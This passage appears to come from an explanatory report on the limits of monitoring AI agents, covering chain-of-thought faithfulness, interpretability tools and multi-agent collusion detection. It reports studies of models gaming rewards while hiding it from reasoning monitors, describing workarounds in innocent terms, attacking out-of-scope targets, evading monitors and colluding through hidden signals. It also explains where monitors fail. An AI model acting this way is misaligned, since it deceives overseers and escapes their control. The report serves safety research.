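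Length is not the only factor. In one set of health questions, testers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like a justification independent of that change. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete properly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion the model already favours), though not necessarily a sign of deliberate concealment.

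A model's written reasoning can also mention a rule that the model then breaks. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could apparently reach the internet. In a subset of runs where violations were especially likely, Astra always considered which targets were within the scope of the exercise, yet it still often attacked targets outside it. It also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so UK AISI couldn't tell how it would have behaved against real targets.

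### A penalty that reached the reasoning text

Developers can make a chain of thought less informative by accident. They train reasoning models partly by having them attempt many tasks and making them more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. Some models learn reward hacking, which means getting the reward through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. A developer can add a penalty for reward hacking, but if the penalty also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it either by giving up the shortcuts or by continuing to take them without mentioning them.

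*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the reasoning text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
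|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions in this run showed more signs of hacking than before, but someone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

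The 61% fall was in how often certain terms appeared, not in the number of hacks that the model admitted. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as their features in the solutions did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 80 of those, down from 89, and did not mention about 46, up from 11. On this rough estimate, most of the change came from additional unmentioned hacks, and the model stopped mentioning relatively few of the old ones.

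Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But leaving the text alone may not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Training favours breaking the rule whenever

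$$R_{\text{break}} - qP > R_{\text{obey}}$$

where the two Rs are the expected rewards for breaking and obeying it, q is the chance of being caught and P is the penalty. If breaking the rule earns 0.9, obeying it earns 0.5, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 2 points, then breaking it is worth 0.7 on average and training favours it. Baum argues that similar incentives favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. A model that talks itself into believing that the rule doesn't apply will break it and collect the reward, so training reinforces the excuse together with the action.

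This argument is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect is in practice, but it fits what OpenAI observed. Astra described its workarounds in more innocent terms than Sol did, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant training pressure acted directly on Astra's reasoning.

Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI tested this by adding an instruction about the reasoning to ordinary test questions, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Developers prefer low scores because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Cheng reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model,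 which went unnoticed because the test didn't exist when Google released the model.

OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to, though much less often if the monitors check its actions as well as its reasoning.

### Opaque serial depth

When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. A complete log of that reasoning wouldn't help explain the answer. The model evidently didn't need to write anything to remember the fact. It may need to write out intermediate steps for a long calculation, because a model can do only a limited number of steps in a row between tokens.

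In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of that limit called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can read.

Counting layers would be a crude way to measure this, since it isn't obvious what counts as one layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the whole calculation down into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Different circuits can compute the same result, so the depth of a network with weights θ is that of the shallowest one:

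$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } p \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(p)$$

Here C ranges over circuits that compute the same function f as the network and are not enormously larger than it. Without the limit on size, a circuit could look up every possible answer in a gigantic table, and its depth would be only about the number of input values. The limit makes little difference for current transformers, because they usually have far more input values than consecutive steps. But without it, a future network that did a very long computation on a small input could look much shallower than it is.

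A small network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
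| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | **9** |

The first hidden layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add. In the second, each unit does its four multiplications at the same time, which counts as one step. Adding the four results takes two steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two subtotals. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Adding 4,000 numbers takes 12 steps, so making a network wider adds much less depth than making it longer.

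For a language model, the researchers have to decide which points in the computation people can read. They treat each token as readable, so in an ordinary transformer the measure covers the work behind one token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, they calculated a depth of at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the bound is 11,662. With only 1,024 tokens it is 11,522, so a longer text barely increases it.

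The figure of 11,662 is an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might do the same job. Most of the 11,662 operations are parts of routine arithmetic, such as adding up long lists of numbers, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemma can take that many steps of reasoning before it writes a word. The measure also doesn't show what the model does with these operations. It is more useful for comparing designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found, for instance, that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque depth than models that use all their weights for every token.

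The measure also shows how much withholding the reasoning hinders an investigator. Suppose Gemma wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it approved the battery report. Someone who can read them never has to account for more than 11,662 operations in a row. For someone who can't, the longest unreadable path could run through all 2,000 tokens and contain up to about 23 million operations. The same bound applies if the text is available but no longer means what it appears to mean. Agents that exchange activations instead of words can build up similarly long paths. If an agent has a permanent memory that only models can read, the paths have no limit, because any amount of earlier computation could have gone into that memory.

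Opaque depth concerns only calculations that have to happen one after another. A transformer does a lot of work in parallel, so it can make even a complicated decision without any written reasoning if the decision needs few consecutive steps. Matching a version number to a product is probably such a decision. A chain of thought is therefore likely to be a better record of how an agent planned a week's work than of why it accepted one document.

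### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can increase the depth without adding weights. In a looped transformer, each token's vector goes through the same block of layers several times before the model picks the next token. Researchers call this recurrent depth. If Φ is the block and h the vectors that enter it,

$$h^{(k+1)} = \Phi\big(h^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, r-1$$

where r is the number of loops. If Gemma 3 27B went through all its layers four times for each token, its bound would rise to about 46,600. The model could do more in its head, so to speak, and would need to write less down.

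Davies and Bearman cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which would still write a chain of thought but depend on it less. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. It reports that, with written reasoning switched off, Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require a number as an immediate answer, so the model can't move its working into the reply. Tests by UK AISI suggest that the length of task Astra can handle without a chain of thought, measured by the time people need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch the reasoning off.

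OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But it found that this control increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and it was still investigating why.

Many safety researchers worry that models will stop reasoning in readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs to keep reasoning readable. Davies and Bearman note that companies have a competitive incentive to use such designs, because a model that doesn't have to put its thoughts into words could be faster and more capable. If the change happened gradually, outsiders might not notice until monitoring failed.

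Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others have replied that the added depth is limited and is similar to adding layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis helps to assess this claim. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors. The row for looped transformers follows from the row above it.

| Design | How opaque depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
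| Transformer with r loops | r × L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that passes its state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Model with a permanent, unreadable memory | No limit |

Pachocki's comparison is right when the number of loops is small and fixed. A model that loops four times has about the same bound as one with four times as many layers, and it still has to write a token before it can go further. The recurrent network in the third row differs because its unreadable computation can continue as long as the text does. A looped model would become more like the recurrent network if developers let the number of loops grow with the problem's difficulty.

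However, the comparison with layers only partly answers the concern, because adding layers also lets a model do more without writing. A very deep ordinary transformer would have a less informative chain of thought too. The usefulness of the written reasoning to an investigator depends on how much the model can do between readable steps, and OpenAI says Astra can do far more than its predecessors. The architecture may be only part of the cause. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

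Outsiders can't tell how much the design contributed without knowing what the design is. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified third parties details of the architecture as well as access to the raw reasoning. They also want developers to publish measures of how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning improves detection. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published only some of this information, although each item had been reported by at least one of them.

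OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also says that the evidence so far comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. These are reasons to worry less about Astra's conduct, but they don't make its transcripts more informative. If a checker writes nothing before it approves an outdated report, the battery company can't learn from the transcript why it did so, however well the checker behaves.

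An investigator can still recompute a looped checker's activations by running the same layers the same number of times. When a model writes less, investigators have to learn more of what it does from its activations. OpenAI is already investigating activation-based monitors as a possible alternative to reading chains of thought.

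## Weights that are open to inspection but largely unread

Monitoring a model's activations, or recomputing them after an accident, helps only if someone can interpret them. Interpretability researchers have so far explained only a small part of how a model's weights and activations produce its behaviour.

### What a weights file contains

The weights of Llama 3.3 70B are about 70 billion numbers, which take up some 140 gigabytes. The file's labels give only each number's place in the calculation, such as the matrix that computes queries in layer 40. No label marks the numbers that deal with batteries, citations or product versions. Training adjusted all the numbers together until the model predicted text well, so nobody chose them individually.

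Activations have no labels either, and looking at them one at a time rarely helps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the features people can interpret are typically combinations of extremely many neurons. Suppose a tiny model's activation has only two numbers, which represent three concepts: (1, 0) for "current cell", (−0.5, 0.87) for "old cell" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "citation". A first number of −0.5 could mean either "old cell" or "citation". If both are present, they add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of "current cell". This encoding works only when few concepts are active at once.

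Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its weights, while only the developer's staff can inspect those of a closed one. In either case, having the weights is not enough to understand the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic, and that Anthropic's researchers still had to work out the cause even though they had the weights and the training data.

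### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate the mixed concepts. Researchers collect many activations from one layer and train the SAE to do two things:

1. Convert an activation, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero.
2. Rebuild the activation by multiplying each feature's strength by a fixed direction and adding up the results.

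In a common version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the texts where it is strongest. If those texts all discuss superseded documents, the label might be "outdated version".

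The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 34 million features explained at least 65% of the variance in activations at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which left up to 35% unexplained. On this measure, guessing the average activation every time scores 0%, and perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The label on a feature is also a guess about what the feature represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that SAEs have unpredictable gaps in the concepts they cover.

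An SAE lists what is present at one point in the calculation, but not what the model does with it. Attribution graphs try to trace that for a single prompt:

1. Researchers train features that reproduce what the small networks in the model's layers compute. Goodfire used 589,824 features for GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers.
2. They run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token.
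3. They remove the weak connections and interpret the diagram that remains.
4. They suppress some of the features in the original model and check that its output changes as the diagram predicts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to examine why Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's result. The correct answer to a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from the model's own earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The battery company would like an explanation of this kind, which identifies two pieces of evidence and shows why one prevailed.

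Attribution graphs might not provide an explanation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs also took the model's attention as given, so they couldn't explain why it attended to one part of its context and not another. If the checker never attended to the version number, the graph would omit the most important step.

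### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English. It uses three copies of a model:

- The target is the model under study, which stays unchanged.
- The verbalizer receives one activation from the target in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a short explanation of it.
- The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

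Researchers train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward when the reconstructor gets closer to the original activation. For the first stage of training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model imagine what a language model might be thinking as it read a text and write summaries of this. After this stage, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The remaining 20–40% could include something important, since a detail such as a version number may account for very little of the variance.

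The reward doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even to be in English. The initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from them keep the text readable. An essay on the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, argues that part of each explanation's style therefore comes from the model that wrote the summaries. The verbalizer and reconstructor don't seem to have developed a private code, because translating the explanations into French barely affected reconstruction.

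Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the explanations described something the model used. They had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An explanation of the model's activation before it wrote the second line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The explanation evidently described part of the model's plan, though some of the altered lines made little sense.

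### Test awareness and the auditing game

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to look for suspicions that Claude doesn't express. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and in under 1% of real conversations. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, such signs appeared 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test in its own text.

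The researchers explained activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware of being tested if at least one explanation referred to a test. If the explanations were independent, a rate of 0.6% per explanation would be enough for 26% of responses to count, because 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ is about 0.26. Ordinary conversations rarely met the same criterion, so random errors can't easily explain the difference. But one phrase that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which may mean only that the model recognised a familiar type of problem.

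Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how much a situation resembled a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote prompts to make them more realistic, and separately pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. The NLA measure generally moved in the expected direction. The researchers use it to compare situations and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

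Researchers also tested NLAs in an auditing game. They first trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting such biases. Auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

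This is a large improvement, but auditors with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. They also benefited from a well-chosen layer, which the researchers knew to use because earlier work had found the concept near the middle of the model. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned the reward-model biases, while those from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only individual habits. When auditors could search the documents from the target's early training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

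### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation included a specific source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. An investigator can check such claims against the text, but has no equally direct way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

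The battery company wants to distinguish a checker that represented the report as covering the old cell from one that represented it as covering the current cell. Descriptions of the two differ in a single claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well an NLA supports distinctions like this, using the reconstructor as the judge. True descriptions beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They beat fluent alternatives with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That second test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with guessing. It also covered only one NLA.

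Training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to do better, because the verbalizer never has to rule out a similar but false description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successfully rebuilding an activation from an explanation shows only that the explanation contains enough information to do so. Similarly, a library call number identifies a book without stating its argument.

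Later work has reduced the problem of invented claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer to write explanations that distinguish between ranges of possible activations, instead of aiming at a single one. This slowed the growth of invented claims in three model families. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the explanations became vague when they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training.

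### The cost of reading a transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say an NLA produces about 500 tokens per activation, and they consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The table covers only one layer and also includes the case where 300 tokens per activation are enough.

| What the NLA reads | Activations | At 300 tokens each | At 500 tokens each |
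|---|---|---|---|
| The checker's 6,240 tokens | 6,240 | 1.9 million | 3.1 million |
| A transcript of a million tokens | 1,000,000 | 300 million | 500 million |
| The same transcript, averaged in blocks of 256 | 3,907 | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |

An investigator trying to understand a million-token transcript would therefore face 300 million tokens of explanation, some of them false. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models, has a public service that offers NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, but by default it explains at most 1,920 tokens an hour (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). At that rate, explaining the checker's run would take over three hours, and explaining the million-token transcript would take 22 days. Researchers can avoid the limit by running the released code themselves.

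The last row of the table reflects a method, tested by Bazzani and Mossing, that averages the activations over a block of text and explains the average. It suits information that persists across the text. When a model invented a record because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, so averaging helped until the block became longer than the passage. A secret word visible mainly at the start of a reply became harder to find as the blocks grew. If the checker registered the version mismatch at only one or two tokens, averaging could hide it.

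### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method appeared in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the calculation:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

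Researchers measure how a small change in the vector at layer ℓ and token t would affect the model's final vectors at that token and later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get one matrix, J, per layer. To read a vector from a layer, they multiply it by that layer's J and apply the model's usual last step, in which W_U converts the vector into a score for every token, giving a ranked list of words.

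In one example, Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer to match.

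The lens covers only part of what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the patterns the lens finds the J-space. These patterns make up under 10% of the model's internal activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. When researchers removed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from passages, but it almost entirely lost the ability to reason in several steps. The lens may therefore reveal much more about deliberate reasoning than about routine judgements, which could include a checker's approval of any draft with a citation.

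### From what a model represents to why it acts

The company also needs to know whether the checker would have acted differently given a different draft. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interpretability tools help answer such questions. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

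They collected many such cases and asked a second AI model to predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The second model did no better with SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than with the transcript alone. This held for both models studied and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually found both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but an NLA explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

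The predictor could read activations but not change them, so the study isn't evidence against methods that do change them, such as swapping "spider" for "ant". It does suggest that describing the checker's internal state would often add little to a careful reading of its transcript.

### Complete access without understanding

Better tools may not solve the whole problem. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran Donkey Kong and two other games. They had the complete wiring diagram, could record all 3,510 transistors without noise, and could remove any of them to see what happened.

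Removing one transistor at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the others stopped only one game. Transistors do simple, general jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and a particular game may happen to depend on one of them, so this result doesn't show that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The other methods also found patterns, but they didn't recover the engineers' account of the chip as a set of parts that store numbers, do arithmetic and carry out instructions.

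The experiment shows that complete records and unlimited interventions don't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording could recognise that their methods had failed only because engineers already understood the chip well. Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model, so labelling a feature "outdated version" could be as misleading as calling part of the chip a "Donkey Kong transistor".

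*What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network stores what it learned about them in millions of weights, which are much harder to understand than the code. If understanding a trained network requires a description of everything it does that is short enough for a person to follow, it may be impossible, however good the tools become.

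A defender of full inspectability can reply that nobody needs to understand everything, just as a mechanic can find out why an engine stalled without understanding every part. When Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the NLA's output suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a native Russian speaker. That one idea, which researchers could check, was enough to lead them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

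Progress is also fast. NLAs and the J-lens both date from 2026, and Bazzani and Mossing had improved NLAs on most of their tests within six months. They also found that NLAs could bring out knowledge the model didn't use when asked directly. Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group or an essayist's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a related tool for explaining what happens between two layers, though it is at an early stage.

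These replies are convincing for questions that an investigator can state in advance and check independently. They don't show that everything relevant is available, because investigators can miss a cause they never thought to look for. Developers could also make their models harder to read. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for benign-looking NLA explanations would encourage activations that satisfy the reader, much as Google's misplaced penalty made written reasoning less informative.

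### Reading several agents at once

If the planner, researcher and checker all run on one model, any finding about its weights applies to all three. Their activations still differ because each agent has its own context. The checker's activations may represent the planner's instruction, but they can't show what the planner left out unless the checker detected the omission.

Most interpretability work across agents looks for secret collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that give each agent a suspicion score based on its activations. They combined the scores across the whole group because the monitor doesn't know which agents are colluding. With four agents there are 11 possible colluding groups of two or more, and with 20 there are more than a million.

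They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Their best methods, trained on committee discussions, scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which one player secretly signalled the count to another. The methods transferred only partly to settings where agents had started colluding without instructions. In one of those settings, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 cases, so a monitor reading their messages would have had very little to find.

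*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) compared the words in different agents' J-spaces, which is possible when all the agents are copies of one model. Before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. In 35 of 50 runs with collusion, the colluding pair shared such a word that neither of the other two agents had. In 4 of 50 honest runs, at least one pair shared such a word that the other two agents lacked.

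Their detector looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest. It needs no labelled examples of collusion and scored 0.92 on committee discussions, compared with 0.99 for trained probes. When the agents had different roles, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts. The battery team's planner, researcher and checker also have different but related jobs.

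Both studies compared two groups of agents, one told to collude and one given no such instruction. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that were told to collude but refused.

| What the probe had to distinguish | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, using the published type of probe | 0.46 |
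| Colluders from refusers, using a probe trained on both | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the context | 0.61 |
| Agents who freely chose to collude from those who declined, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights from honest ones, with no instruction | 0.995 |

The published type of probe couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers at all. The fourth row is the best evidence that activations contain information about the decision, since every agent in that test had received the same prompt. But when Mohsin and Rahman allowed one false alarm per hundred honest discussions, this probe caught only 45% of attempts to collude. The last row shows that a probe can work even when the agents' prompts contain no instruction for it to detect, though it may partly respond to other traces of the training that gave those agents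 their goal.

Molinari and Bettineschi's comparison of 86 colluders with 33 honest agents is open to the same objection. Their card-game experiment is less open to it because they changed the receiver's activations and observed the effect. When they swapped the patterns for "hot" and "negative", the receiver read 57% of negative signals as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the patterns for random pairs of words had no such effect. They had found part of the process by which one agent decoded another's hidden message.

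Nobody on the battery team was hiding anything, and perhaps none of the agents ever represented the job of matching the report to the product, which had not been assigned. An investigator could find the omission without reading any activations, by comparing the planner's instructions with what the client needed.

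## Coordination that passes through no message

Agents can act in a coordinated way even when no message between them mentions it. Their behavior may have a common cause, since copies of one model with similar prompts tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Or they may influence each other through their surroundings, as when one agent changes a price, a file or a public listing and another reacts to the change. An investigator who reads only the messages will miss both. Even with a complete record of what the agents did, an investigator may find it hard to tell a common cause from influence.

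### Copies that agree without contact

Suppose two copies of a model each have to choose between A and B, and in their context each picks A with probability 0.9. They have no contact and draw their own random numbers. Both pick A 81% of the time and both pick B 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

Someone who saw them agree in 82 trials out of 100 would have no evidence that they had communicated.

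Real agents often make the same choice even when they have far more than two options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of agents that had to build a text-based fantasy game together. In an early version, all the agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. Of 30 agents, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) called "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from those 30 would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time, although the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

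When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction, with no guidance on the subject, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents that share a repository might copy a name from one another, but copying is a less likely explanation for a match across separate runs.

Agents that behave alike can all end up worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies would defect in the same round without any agreement if, for example, each worked out that the game was about to end. But these agents could talk to one another, so the result doesn't show whether they defected together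 because they were alike or because of something they had discussed.

People also converge without talking. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated this strategic matching from similarity that appears without any reward for matching. They asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as to name a city. To see how far players adjusted their answers to the reward, they rewarded some for any valid answer, some for matching another player and some for differing. Even when any valid answer earned the reward, every model agreed with copies of itself more often than people agreed with one another.

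| Players earned a reward for | Copies of one model agreed | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 72% | 31% |
| Differing | 27% | 3.5% |

Copies are thus good at making the same choice and bad at making different ones. Telling the models that they were playing against an identical copy made little difference on average.

Models don't always share a convention, though. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but the players have not agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well when paired with itself. In one game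 its partner was GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean "dog".

GPT-5.2 did worse when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that models from the same family coordinate better than mixed groups because their answers vary less, which doesn't require any insight into the partner.

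### The same identifier in four prompts

A common cause can be a string of characters that looks irrelevant. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four agents decide, without contact, whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f was the fraction that took part. Each prompt also contained an agent identifier of 32 random digits and letters, unrelated to the task.

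GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the identifier much as a person might use a coin. Their choices mostly followed a simple rule, although the models may not compute it in this form. The identifier is a number below 2¹²⁸, and the agent takes part if

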